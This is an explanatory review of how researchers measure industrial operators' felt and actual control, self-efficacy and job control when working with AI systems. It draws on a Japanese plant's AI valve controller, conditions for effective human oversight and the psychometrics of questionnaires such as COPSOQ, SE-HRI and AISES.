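# Measuring operators' perceived control and efficacy when they work with AI systems

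## Perceived control, self-efficacy and actual control

Operators in factories, chemical plants and control rooms increasingly share their work with AI systems. An operator here is anyone who runs, works beside or supervises a machine as part of a job. The AI systems recommend settings, schedule tasks, move parts or run a whole process, and the operator often stays on to watch them and step in. Psychologists and engineers use questionnaires, ratings, time-estimation tasks and bodily signals to measure how much control operators feel they have and how able they feel. They do this partly to understand well-being at work and partly for safety, because employers and regulators count on operators being able to control the machines.

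At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with nearly the same boiling point. Two valves keep the liquid inside the column at the right level. Conventional automatic control could not handle the disturbances caused by rain and snow, so operators set the valves by hand. In August 2020 the plant's owner (then JSR, now ENEOS Materials) and the automation company Yokogawa began to hand this job to an AI controller trained on a simulator. At first the controller only calculated valve settings, and the operators typed them into the plant's control system. Later the controller moved the valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran for 35 days without a break and that "only monitoring was needed".

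The operators were uneasy at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story on the company's website, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls during those 35 days from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. It was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The plant could in fact stop it at any time and return to ordinary control, and the operators later grew comfortable with it. The story is a vendor's account of its own success and includes no measurement of what the operators felt, but it raises the question of what such a measurement should cover.

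### Five meanings of control

The sense of agency is the experience, during or just after an action, of having caused its effect. An operator normally has it when she types in a valve setting and sees the level fall. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency, which involves no reflection, from a judgement of agency, the explicit verdict that "I did this" or "something else did". Both can be mistaken. In experiments covered by the review, some people disowned their own actions when the result did not match what they expected, and others claimed an effect they had not produced because it did match. To measure the judgement, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people supervise a simulated aircraft and then rate how strongly they felt they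 had caused its avoiding manoeuvres, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong).

Perceived control is a belief, and a person can hold it without having acted recently. An operator who has touched nothing all night may still be convinced that she could change what the controller does and what results. Schunk, in *Self efficacy and academic motivation*, calls perceived control an umbrella term with various definitions. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, include under it both self-efficacy and locus of control (a person's general belief that events lie within or outside their own influence). For work with AI systems, it is more useful to define perceived control narrowly, as how far a person believes they can influence what a particular system does and what results.

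Bandura (1982), in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*, describes self-efficacy as a person's judgement of how well they can carry out the actions that a coming situation will require. A person can easily have self-efficacy without perceived control, or the reverse. A veteran operator at Yokkaichi might be certain that he can hold the level by hand in a snowstorm but think that he no longer has any say over the valves. A trainee might know that the stop function works but doubt that she could run the column after using it.

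Job control, or autonomy, is the freedom a job gives to decide how, when and in what order to work. The usual questionnaires, which are based on Robert Karasek's work, combine decision authority with skill discretion, meaning the chance to use and develop skills. *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease* uses three questions for the first and six for the second. Job control and control over a machine can change in opposite directions. Operators who no longer have to keep adjusting two valves may be freer to arrange their shift, but they have less control over what happens in the column.

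Actual control is the extent to which the operator's actions change what the system does and what results. Laboratory researchers quantify it by counting four kinds of case, which *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* sets out: action followed by the outcome, action without the outcome, the outcome without action, and neither. A common index is the rate of the outcome after an action minus its rate without one. Suppose the level in a column drifts 40 times in a month. The operator overrides the AI in 20 of these cases, and the level recovers in 18 of them (90%). She doesn't intervene in the other 20, and it recovers in 17 (85%). If the two sets of cases were comparable, her overrides raised the chance of recovery by only five percentage points, even though the level recovered in 35 of the 40 cases.

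Frequencies alone do not fully measure actual control. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* defines controllability by whether the available actions lead to the desired outcomes quickly, reliably and cheaply enough, and an intervention that takes ten minutes to work may be useless in a plant. Frequencies also cannot show the effect of a control that nobody uses. If an emergency stop goes unused for 35 days, there is nothing to compare, so somebody has to press it in a test to find out what it does.

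The table gives the span of each concept and a sample question. The job control question comes from the questionnaire in *Relationships between job characteristics and occupational well-being*, and the agency question adapts the rating of Berberian and colleagues. The other questions are illustrations for the Yokkaichi column.

| Concept | Span | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | One action and its effect | How strongly did you feel that you caused that change in the level? |
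| Perceived control | One system, over a shift or longer | If you disagree with what the AI is doing to the valves, how far can you change it? |
| Self-efficacy | One task, now or in future | How sure are you that you could hold the level by hand in heavy rain? |
| Job control | A whole job | "Do you have an influence on the pace of your work?" |
| Actual control | One system, under stated conditions | When an operator stops the AI, do the valves return to manual, and how fast? (For a test or a log to answer.) |

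Job control is a feature of the job, but researchers mostly measure it by asking the person who does the job, so a score partly reflects that person's perception.

Trust, workload and situation awareness are also separate concepts. Trust is the belief that a system will do what it should. When the Yokkaichi team told Yokogawa that the reliability of their AI was "100%", they expressed trust but did not address their own influence. Workload is the mental and physical demand of a task as the person experiences it. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next.

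### Levels of automation

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does. Berberian and colleagues defined their levels using four steps: detecting a problem (another aircraft on the flight path), deciding on a response (a new heading), carrying it out (entering the heading on the autopilot with a scroll wheel) and engaging the command (pressing the button that puts it into effect). The machine detected the problem at every level, and each higher level automated one more step.

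| Level | Deciding | Carrying out | Engaging | Counterpart at Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operators choose and enter the valve settings |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Operator | Operator | Operators type in the settings that the AI calculates |
| Automatic decision and implementation | Machine | Machine | Operator | None reported; the AI would enter a setting and wait for approval |
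| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine | The AI moves the valves |

An operator who approves an AI system's changes with a single click works at the level of automatic decision and implementation. In a chemical plant, the changes are often to set-points, the target values for an ordinary control loop. Yokogawa describes set-ups in which AI proposes set-points to the operator, enters them itself, or bypasses them and moves the valves, so what the AI adjusts matters as well as who triggers the change. Operators may pass through several levels within one project. The chemical company Evonik and its partner Siemens plan to start new functions in observing and advisory modes and only then let them act within safety limits, according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*.

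Trade surveys use coarser scales that grade companies or whole plants. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* cites a survey in which 400 executives in energy and chemicals rated their companies' current level at an average of 3.52 on a scale from 0 to 5, with a target of 4.02 by 2030. At level 4, a system makes certain operating decisions alone and notifies the operator. These ratings are too broad to describe what any one operator can do.

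The level of automation also does not determine how much actual control remains. Participants in the flight simulator could only watch under full automatic control. The Yokkaichi column ran at the same level of automation, but the plant could stop the AI and return to ordinary operation.

### Human oversight and its four conditions

Employers and regulators expect an overseer, among other things, to stop the AI when something looks wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or legal provisions call for it. Technology may support them, and the work is often spread across an organisation. At Yokkaichi,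 the operators at their screens did one part, the colleague who answered the phone did another, and the engineers who later revised the controller did a third. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Effectiveness doesn't depend on how the overseer feels, so someone who feels helpless but still prevents the accident has overseen the system effectively.

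*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively, each necessary and together sufficient. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and the paper leaves open how much of each condition is enough, since that depends on the setting. The conditions are still useful for judging what an employer could learn from an operator's feeling of control.

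The first condition is causal power, meaning that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person beside an assembly robot might need a stop button or a manual control. Sense of agency and perceived control both concern this power, so an overseer's feelings are most likely to be accurate about this condition, though they can still be wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An overseer would feel the same control with a broken stop button as with a working one until somebody needed to use it.

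Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what they would do. Self-efficacy may partly reflect this knowledge, because a person who has practised fault-finding has some basis for confidence. But an operator who has not noticed a fault can be entirely confident while it develops, because they do not feel that anything is missing.

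Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Operators can report exhaustion more easily than drifting attention, because noticing the drift takes some attention.

A feeling of control gives no information about whether an overseer has fitting intentions, meaning the will to mitigate risks. A supervisor who cares only about output may feel fully in charge of a production line while letting hazards pass. In a badly designed job, the feeling can even conflict with the purpose of oversight. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers who overwrite a system's outputs in order to feel needed. Job control is linked to intentions more indirectly. Sterz and colleagues list autonomy among the job characteristics that promote motivation, so a job with more autonomy might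 help produce good intentions, but a high job-control score would not show that it had done so.

Competence means knowing what to do and being able to do it. They left it off the list because they think the other conditions already cover both.

### When felt and actual control part company

Felt control, which here means the sense of agency and perceived control together, can be high or low, and so can actual control. All four combinations occur in industry, or easily could.

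At Yokkaichi, the operators at first typed in the AI's settings themselves, so they could presumably have refused any change. They had control and probably felt that they did. The nervous phone calls came later, when the AI moved the valves but the plant could still stop it. This looks like low perceived control with high actual control, which Ly and colleagues consider dangerous because people who perceive no control can become helpless even when they have it. But the operators may have known how to stop the AI and been unsure whether they were allowed to. If they did need permission, they had less actual control than the plant did.

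The worker who relies on a disconnected stop button has high felt control and low actual control. So does an operator who is prompted to approve every set-point change but doesn't know that the system applies each change after a time-out whatever she does. Gaube and colleagues call this general problem an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. A system that performs well may strengthen the illusion. Ly and colleagues review evidence that frequent good outcomes can raise perceived control whether or not the person's actions cause them. That evidence concerns rewards in general, not plants, so applying it to an operator whose AI keeps the level steady is a plausible guess.

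In the remaining case, perceived and actual control are both low. For example, an operator may have a split second to cancel a robot's movement and know that she cannot react in time. Researchers would call her belief well calibrated because her perceived control matches her actual control. Her accurate belief does not make her an effective overseer, but it gives her a reason to complain about the design.

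A rating of felt control cannot by itself distinguish the operator who types in settings from the worker whose stop button doesn't work. To show that a feeling of control is illusory, a researcher must know how much control the person actually has and be able to vary it. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* says this is almost never possible outside the laboratory. Machines may be a partial exception, since an engineer can test a stop button in a way that nobody can test a person's influence over, say, their career.

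### Reliability and validity

Scale reliability is how consistently a questionnaire measures whatever it measures. It includes agreement among the questions and stability over time. Researchers express agreement as Cronbach's alpha or McDonald's omega, which normally lie between 0 and 1, and many want at least 0.7. Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *The Sense of Agency Scale*, tested a questionnaire on people's general sense of agency, with statements such as "I am in full control of what I do". Its two parts had omegas of 0.78 and 0.76, and when 91 of the 236 respondents answered again two months later, the correlations with their first answers were 0.78 and 0.74. Agreement can differ between parts of the same questionnaire. In *Psychosocial work environment and health when entering or leaving a managerial position*, two questions on decision authority had an alpha of 0.79, while four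 on skill discretion had an alpha of only 0.60.

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, and a highly reliable instrument may still not be valid. A "control" questionnaire, for example, could give very consistent scores but actually measure trust in the AI. One check is to compare a scale with scales for related concepts. Tapal and colleagues found that their scale correlated with the parts of a general self-efficacy scale at between 0.27 and 0.43 (ignoring the sign), and with locus of control at about 0.35, which suggests that the concepts are related but separate. A scale that claims only to measure perceived control should not be judged by whether it agrees with actual control. If the worker with the disconnected stop button scores high on such a scale, it has correctly measured how much control the worker feels.

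## Questionnaires for control and self-efficacy

Questionnaires are an easy way to find out how much control a whole shift of operators feel they have, or how capable they feel. But a questionnaire's name is a poor guide to what it measures, so anyone choosing one for a workplace needs to read the questions and check whom researchers tested it on.

### Building and testing a scale

Researchers start by defining the concept and writing more items (questions or statements) than they need. Tapal and colleagues wrote 36 statements for their Sense of Agency Scale, 20 of them about lacking agency. Doctoral students and academics who knew the topic judged how well the statements fitted the concept. Then 236 people from a student pool at the University of Haifa rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the first 40 also commented on clarity. The team kept 13 statements that people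 understood, that received varied answers and that correlated with one another.

Turja, Rantanen and Oksanen (2019), in *Robot use self-efficacy in healthcare work (RUSH)*, first held eight group interviews with 40 home-care employees about how they spent their time at work. They then wrote a questionnaire on care workers' confidence with robots and tried it on 15 nursing students.

The next step is factor analysis. If people who agree with one item also tend to agree with certain others, those items may reflect a single underlying factor. The analysis estimates how many factors are needed to explain the correlations and gives each item a loading, which measures how closely the item is related to a factor. Researchers usually drop items that have low loadings or load on two factors.

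A questionnaire's factor structure can differ between language versions, as it did for the Self-Efficacy in Human-Robot Interaction scale (SE-HRI), which Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Nikolai Bock published in 2018. The scale has 18 statements, such as "I could teach a robot to complete easy tasks", and in English they all measure one factor. *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of human–robot interaction self-efficacy scale* describes a translation that 300 people answered online in 2023. Their answers gave two factors, and the team dropped five items. The team then tested the scale on a new sample of 500 with a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers fix the structure beforehand and check how closely it reproduces the correlations. The team called the result robust, but it was borderline, because RMSEA, an index of misfit, was 0.081 and even lenient researchers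 want no more than 0.08.

Dropping questionnaire items on statistical grounds can remove exactly what an employer wants to know. The HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that collects and rates questionnaires on human-robot interaction, lists all 18 SE-HRI items. If the Chinese version keeps the same order, one of the five items its team dropped was "I am very confident in my abilities to control a robot". *From AI adaptation to innovation*, a study of employees' confidence with AI, dropped the item about using AI without help from its three-item measure, partly because of a low loading. That item may have been the best of the three for an operator who works alone on a night shift.

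Researchers then compare the new scale with other measures. Turja and colleagues expected their scale to correlate at more than 0.21 with general self-efficacy, extraversion, interest in technology and use of technical aids at work, and negatively, at the same strength, with weariness with constant change. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 in absolute value. Interest in technology had the strongest correlation, and weariness with change fell short of the threshold.

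Comparing a scale with people's behaviour is harder. Turja and colleagues could hardly have done so, because care robots were only just arriving in Finland when they ran their surveys. The Chinese team compared the SE-HRI only with other questionnaires and recommended that future studies also observe what people do. Without behavioural evidence, a plant has no grounds for using a scale to decide who is fit to supervise a robot.

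### Reliability and measurement error

Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of items and on how strongly the answers to them correlate. The standardised form, which treats all items as if their answers had the same spread, is:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the mean correlation between pairs of items. Four items with a mean correlation of 0.5 give (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. Eight items with the same mean correlation would give 0.89, although the individual items would be no better.

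An alpha of 0.80 sounds respectable, but it leaves a lot of error in one person's score. Suppose that operators answer the four items from 1 to 7, that each operator's score is the average, and that the scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 point. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between the score somebody gets and the score they would get without measurement error, is:

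SD × √(1 − α) = 1 × √0.20 ≈ 0.45 points

A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is √2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.636. To be significant at the 95% level, a change must exceed 1.96 × 0.636 ≈ 1.247 points. If an operator's score falls from 5 to 4 after the plant installs an AI controller, the fall could be measurement error. Her score would have to fall by at least 1.25 points, because an average of four whole numbers moves in steps of 0.25.

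Even this threshold may be too low, because alpha only reflects disagreement among the items on one occasion, and people also answer differently from week to week. On one part of the Sense of Agency Scale, answers given two months apart correlated at 0.74. Using 0.74 in place of alpha raises the threshold to about 1.41 points, though some of those people's sense of agency may really have changed in that time.

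Change can be measured more precisely in a team's average score than in one operator's. With 25 operators whose errors are independent, measurement error in the mean change shrinks by a factor of five, and the threshold falls from 1.24 to about 0.25. A four-item scale may therefore be adequate for tracking a department even if it is far too short for tracking individual operators.

### Self-efficacy with robots

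Bandura held that people judge their own efficacy from four kinds of information. Their past successes and failures at a task usually count most. They also watch people like themselves succeed or fail, listen to what others tell them about their abilities, and notice physical reactions, such as a pounding heart, that may convince them they can't cope. An operator who has restarted a robot cell fifty times has better grounds for confidence than one whose supervisor has told him he'll be fine. *Not Your Cup of Tea?* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Bock and Brockmann, 2017) reports an experiment with 60 students that fits this account: any interaction with a robot raised their self-efficacy for dealing with robots.

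Bandura also wanted task-specific items because success at one task is evidence about that task and perhaps a few similar ones, and a general score mixes that evidence with everything else the person does. He advised researchers to ask people what they *can* do at graded levels of difficulty, and to have them rate how sure they are from 0 to 100. For the robot cell, an operator might rate how sure she is that she can restart it after a routine stop, and then after a fault she has never seen. She might answer 95 and 30, a difference that would be hidden if she rated only a general statement about being able to handle problems.

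The evidence mostly supports him. General self-efficacy correlated at no more than 0.33 with the scale of Turja and colleagues, so the two shared at most about 11% of their variance. A later analysis of practical nurses from the same Finnish project found that robot-use self-efficacy predicted acceptance of care robots better than general self-efficacy did. General scales allow comparison between jobs that have no tasks in common, though, and researchers still use them to study work with AI. *A study of the impact of AI-employee collaboration on employee innovation behavior* used one, but acknowledges that an AI-specific scale would have been a better match. It also describes as conjecture its assumption that confidence spreads from AI work to everything else.

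The SE-HRI is only partly specific by Bandura's standard. Respondents rate statements about "a robot" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), but the statements don't specify which robot or how hard the task is. Some items measure judgements of capability well. One is about whether respondents "could find a way to change its behavior" if a robot did something wrong, which is close to what an overseer has to do. Others, such as "Robots are easy to control", are about robots more than about the respondent, and one is about feeling comfortable.

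Many respondents also had little experience to draw on. The Chinese team showed people a picture of a robot and asked them to imagine interacting with it. Most of these respondents were between 19 and 25 years old. *Survey on self-efficacy in HRI* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2016) invited subscribers to an academic mailing list to fill in an online survey and offered them a raffle for shopping vouchers. If that survey was used to develop the original scale, some of the respondents probably had an unusual interest in robots.

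RUSH, a scale by Turja and colleagues, has six items, or three in its short form, each answered from 1 to 5. It measures confidence at work, mainly confidence in learning to use care robots, to do simple programming on them with training, and to guide colleagues. It therefore suits a hospital that has ordered robots but not yet received them better than a factory where operators have worked beside robots for years. The short form was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.84 to 0.87 in three samples of Finnish nurses, home-care workers and physiotherapists. Response rates for the online surveys were only 9 to 11%. The respondents were very confident, even about programming, but people who like technology may have been more likely to answer, which would make the average too high.

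### AI self-efficacy

The AI Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES), from Wang and Chuang's *Artificial intelligence self-efficacy* (2023), has become a common choice for measuring self-efficacy with AI. It has 22 items, answered from 1 to 7, in four parts: assistance, anthropomorphic interaction, comfort with AI and technological skills. The skills part is the main one that fits Bandura's definition of self-efficacy. The sample AISES items in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* include statements that AI products are helpful for learning and that the respondent feels "very relaxed" when interacting with them. An operator could agree with both statements without knowing how to correct an AI system's mistake.

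One item does fit. As worded in *Turkish adaptation of the Artificial Intelligence Self-Efficacy Scale (AISES)*, it is the RUSH item about learning simple programming, with "AI technologies/products" in place of "care robots".

The original AISES had an alpha of 0.958, but much of that comes from its length. By the formula above, 22 items reach 0.958 with a mean inter-item correlation of only about 0.51, and four items with that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.81. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* reported an alpha of 0.979. Such a high value can mean that items are redundant or that people gave the same answer to every item. The scale has no reverse-scored items, so a person who ticks "strongly agree" throughout gets the maximum score of 154.

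Researchers who study employees often shorten the scale. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* uses nine items on comfort and skills, with an alpha of 0.855 among 311 workers. One item, "I find it easy to make AI technology/products perform the actions I want", comes close to measuring perceived control. Another is about not worrying about pressing the wrong button and causing risks. In a chemical plant, either a skilled or a careless operator could score high on that item.

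*AI Self-Efficacy and Innovative Work Behavior in Hospitality and Tourism* uses three items adapted from a questionnaire on psychological empowerment. They concern employees' ability to use AI tools for their own job tasks, and don't mix confidence with comfort and approval as the AISES does. The five-item AI Learning Readiness Self-Efficacy scale (2026) is about learning, like RUSH. Its developers tested it on about 20,000 adults in 12 countries. WorkAI's *New Validated Measure Supports Research on AI Readiness at Work*, an announcement from the research project behind the scale, recommends it for finding groups of employees who need more support and for tracking confidence as a workplace adopts AI. Neither use requires employees to be able to supervise an AI system, so a plant should not treat the scores as evidence that they can.

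### Job control

Karasek's Job Content Questionnaire was developed from national surveys of American workers. Its nine control items cover decision authority and skill discretion, and people answer them (one is about having a lot of say about what happens on the job) on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Combining the two parts into a single score can hide the effects of AI. If a plant lets an AI controller operate its valves and trains the operators to diagnose the controller's faults, their skill discretion may rise while their decision authority falls, and the total may not change. An employer would do better to report the two parts separately.

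The Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ) covers many aspects of the work environment. Its scale for job control, Influence at Work, has four items, such as "Do you have a large degree of influence on the decisions concerning your work?" According to *Entering the new normal*, the five possible answers are scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The 2019 version, COPSOQ III, also has a scale called Control over Working Time. *Psychometric validation of the Czech Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ III)* reports that the developers added this scale and three others to reflect changes such as digitalisation and insecure work. Companies must include the core items and can add optional ones.

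COPSOQ has been tested far more on ordinary employees than any of the self-efficacy scales. *COPSOQ III in Germany* (Lincke, Vomstein and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from more than 250,000 people. In Sweden, *Validation of the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire Version III* used a random sample of 2,847 employees, including blue-collar workers, and another 1,818 people at 51 workplaces. Answers differed enough between workplaces to justify calculating an average for each one, which matters to an employer who wants to compare two plants. In Australia, *Validation and benchmarks for the Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire (COPSOQ III)* found good reliability for 33 of the 38 scales, including Influence at Work, and similar results across occupational groups. The two-item scale for variation at work was so inconsistent that the paper advises against using it in Australia.

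The Work Design Questionnaire, which Frederick Morgeson and Stephen Humphrey published in 2006, has 77 items answered on a five-point agreement scale. Nine concern autonomy, with three each for scheduling, decisions and methods. Morgeson and Humphrey tested the questionnaire on 540 people in 243 jobs. Measuring the three kinds of autonomy separately is useful when an AI does only part of the managing. For example, an AI scheduler that fixes the order of tasks would probably lower scheduling autonomy first and might not affect autonomy over methods.

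A survey with no room for nine items could use two from the VBBA, a Dutch questionnaire, as *The moderating role of psychosocial work factors* did. These items are about choosing the order of one's tasks and organising one's own work, so they cover scheduling well but not decisions about the process.

None of these job-control items mentions an AI system, so a fall in the score doesn't show that AI caused it. Two newer questionnaires cover what algorithms do at work. In *Algorithmic management*, Röttgen, Dzaack and colleagues (2025) developed COMAMA, an 11-item scale for how far workers think an algorithm has taken over the steps of their work, and tested it on 1,005 workers in Germany, in ordinary jobs and on online platforms. The Algorithmic Management Questionnaire, which *The moderating role of techno-related control* uses, has 20 items on exposure to algorithmic monitoring, goal setting,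 scheduling and other functions. Either could be used alongside a job-control scale. If COMAMA scores rise after an AI project while scores for influence at work don't change, the algorithm has probably taken over steps that the workers didn't mind losing or had never decided themselves.

### General agency and need satisfaction

Tapal and colleagues deliberately designed the Sense of Agency Scale not to refer to any particular situation. Factor analysis divided its 13 items into a positive part ("I am the author of my actions") and a negative part ("The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me"). The two parts correlated at only −0.39, so a low score on one does not necessarily mean a high score on the other. In a second study, with 408 members of an Israeli online panel, the team removed two items that had loaded on both factors, and the remaining 11 fitted the two-part structure acceptably.

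Later studies mostly confirmed the two-factor structure. Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency*, confirmed it in an online survey of 8,237 people in Japan. Hurault, Broc and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, found the same two factors among 517 French speakers after dropping some items with weak loadings. Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues (2026), in *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)*, tested a Turkish version on 316 adults from the general community.

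The scale's lack of context is a serious drawback for studying operators. Its items don't refer to a particular shift, so it is no use for comparing a shift with the AI on and a shift with it off. It can help to separate people who feel little agency in general from people who feel little agency with a particular machine, but even then, work may influence the answers. An order picker who follows instructions from a headset all day might well agree with "I am just an instrument in the hands of somebody or something else" because they are thinking of the headset.

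Scales of basic psychological needs come from self-determination theory, in which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale has 24 items, and Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) validated it on university students in four countries. Its autonomy items cover feeling free and having a choice, and its competence items cover feeling capable. Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues (2010) made a version for work and tested it on Dutch-speaking employees. The autonomy items come close to measuring job control, but they also measure whether people endorse what they do, so an operator who follows a strict procedure she believes in may score high on autonomy and low on Influence at Work. The competence items measure how capable people feel in general, while self-efficacy is about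 a particular task ahead, so these items would be little help in measuring an operator's confidence about handling a rare emergency.

### Perceived control over a particular AI system

The instruments described so far cover a person's abilities, a whole job or a whole life. Employers often want to know how much influence operators think they have over one particular system, but few validated scales measure this. The new AI-specific scales of 2026 mostly measure related concepts. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers 13 items, or six in a short form, on whether an AI seems to understand the user's values and act on them. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) presents a scale for how predictable a system seems, but a user could find a system perfectly predictable and still have no influence over it.

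Two scales for working with an AI as a partner come closer. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) reports three studies of them with 409 participants. One scale has a separate part for the person's contribution to the joint work, as distinct from the AI's. This could show whether operators feel that their own work still matters, which is related to control. But an operator who types in all the AI's settings contributes a great deal and may still have no say in choosing them.

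So researchers write their own items, and their labels don't reliably match what the items measure. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) studies an AI that guides people through online content. Its four items for perceived control include a good one, "I could change direction at any time", but also one about whether changes matched the user's expectations, which is closer to predictability. Its three items for sense of agency include one about having influence over the recommendations, which by the usual definitions belongs under perceived control, and one about understanding why the system recommended something, which fits neither concept.

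The label "perceived control" is also used for measures unrelated to steering a system. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) measures perceived control over one's personal data. *Algorithmic management and employee innovation* measures the feeling of being controlled *by* an algorithm, so a high score means that the worker feels constrained. Pooling that study with others because they share the label would give its result the wrong sign.

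Respondents may not separate agency from control. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between ratings of agency and control by people using a creative AI tool. People who make a picture with a tool may in fact feel both or neither. But the survey used the phrase "sense of agency" in its questions, and users who didn't know the term may have read it as control. A safer question for operators would describe an event, such as "If you disagreed with the last change the AI made, could you have undone it?"

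### Trust is a different question

A trust scale measures what people expect of the system. The standard example in industry is the scale by George Charalambous, Sarah Fletcher and Philip Webb (2016) for people who work directly with robots. Its ten items cover areas including the robot's performance and physical attributes. The scale scores 85% on the checklist of good practice in its HRI Scale Database entry, *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration*. But it failed two checks that matter here, because the developers had fewer than ten respondents for each item in the initial pool and reported no test of validity. The database does not have permission to publish the items, so a company would have to get them from the paper or the developers.

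General trust scales easily reach high internal consistency. The Short Trust in Automation Scale, for example, had an alpha of 0.95 in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). But high consistency doesn't justify using a trust scale to measure perceived control. One operator may trust an AI controller completely because she has never had to intervene, while another may distrust it but feel safe because she can always switch it off.

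Gong and Gong (2026), in *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents*, surveyed 312 people in China who had used AI to help develop software but were not professional developers. Three items measured whether users felt free to interrupt the AI at any time, could easily change parts of the result, and could control where it was heading. The article calls this sense of agency, but the items are about perceived control. Other items measured trust, how accurate and consistent the AI seemed, how well users could follow its reasoning, and how closely it kept to their intentions.

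Gong and Gong expected that people who felt more agency would think the AI more accurate and therefore trust it more. The link from agency to perceived accuracy was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.60 for following the AI's reasoning and 0.48 for its keeping to the user's intentions. The indirect effect of agency on trust through perceived accuracy was 0.066 and not statistically significant (p = 0.052), with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.135.

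Felt agency and trust correlated at 0.23, and the model had no direct path between them. The results did not support one proposed explanation of the connection, but they don't show that felt agency failed to predict trust. Participants answered all the questions in a single sitting. Gong and Gong estimated that 24 to 37% of the variation in the main items came from this shared method, which may also account for some of the correlation.

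They suggest that users who can intervene put their confidence in themselves rather than in the AI. The survey gives this little support. Its three items on self-efficacy in the user's field, including confidence in spotting the AI's errors, were almost uncorrelated with agency (−0.015). A measure of skill in steering the AI might have given a different result. Overseers need to feel both free to intervene and competent to judge when they should, and the near-zero correlation shows that people can feel the first without the second.

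### Who the scales were tested on

A scale that works for students may not work for operators, who could read the items differently or give much less varied answers. The table lists the main instruments and who took part in testing each one. Where an instrument has many versions, the table gives the sample most relevant to industrial work.

| Instrument | Items and answers | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
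| SE-HRI | 18 (13 in Chinese), 1–6 | Chinese version: online respondents, mostly aged 19–25 |
| RUSH | 6 or 3, 1–5 | Finnish nurses, home-care workers and physiotherapists |
| AISES | 22, 1–7 | Mainly students and educators; later clinical nurses |
| Job Content Questionnaire, control scale | 9, four-point | Workers in national surveys |
| COPSOQ, Influence at Work | 4, scored 0–100 | Employees in many countries, blue-collar workers included |
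| Work Design Questionnaire, autonomy | 9, five-point | People in 243 jobs |
| COMAMA | 11 | Platform workers and other workers in Germany |
| Sense of Agency Scale | 13 or 11, 1–7 | Students and an online panel |

The job-control scales are therefore the best-justified choice for a factory floor, although they are the least specific about AI. The self-efficacy scales are closer to the subject, but industrial operators don't appear as a separate group in any of the samples listed for them. A company could test one on its own staff. HRI Scale Database's rule of ten people per item would require 180 operators for the full SE-HRI, more than many plants employ. The short form of RUSH would require only 30, but the company would have to replace the care robots in the items with its own machines, and Turja and colleagues' results would no longer support the new wording.

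## Experiments in which people rate their control

In the laboratory, researchers can set how much control a person actually has and compare it with how much the person reports feeling. They program a simple on-screen task so that the computer carries out, corrects or ignores the person's commands, and they ask for a rating after every trial. If the rating rises when they have reduced the person's control, they know the rating is wrong.

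### Two accounts of felt control

The comparator model comes from research on how the brain controls movement. When a person sends a command to her muscles, her brain also predicts what she will see, hear and feel, and compares that prediction with the actual feedback. If they match, she feels that she caused the event. A mismatch weakens that feeling, and a large enough one removes it. For example, an operator who turns a dial expects the pointer to move at once. If it moves a second later, or the wrong way, she will suspect that something else moved it. If the model is right, felt control should follow actual control fairly closely, because a machine that ignores or alters commands produces mismatches.

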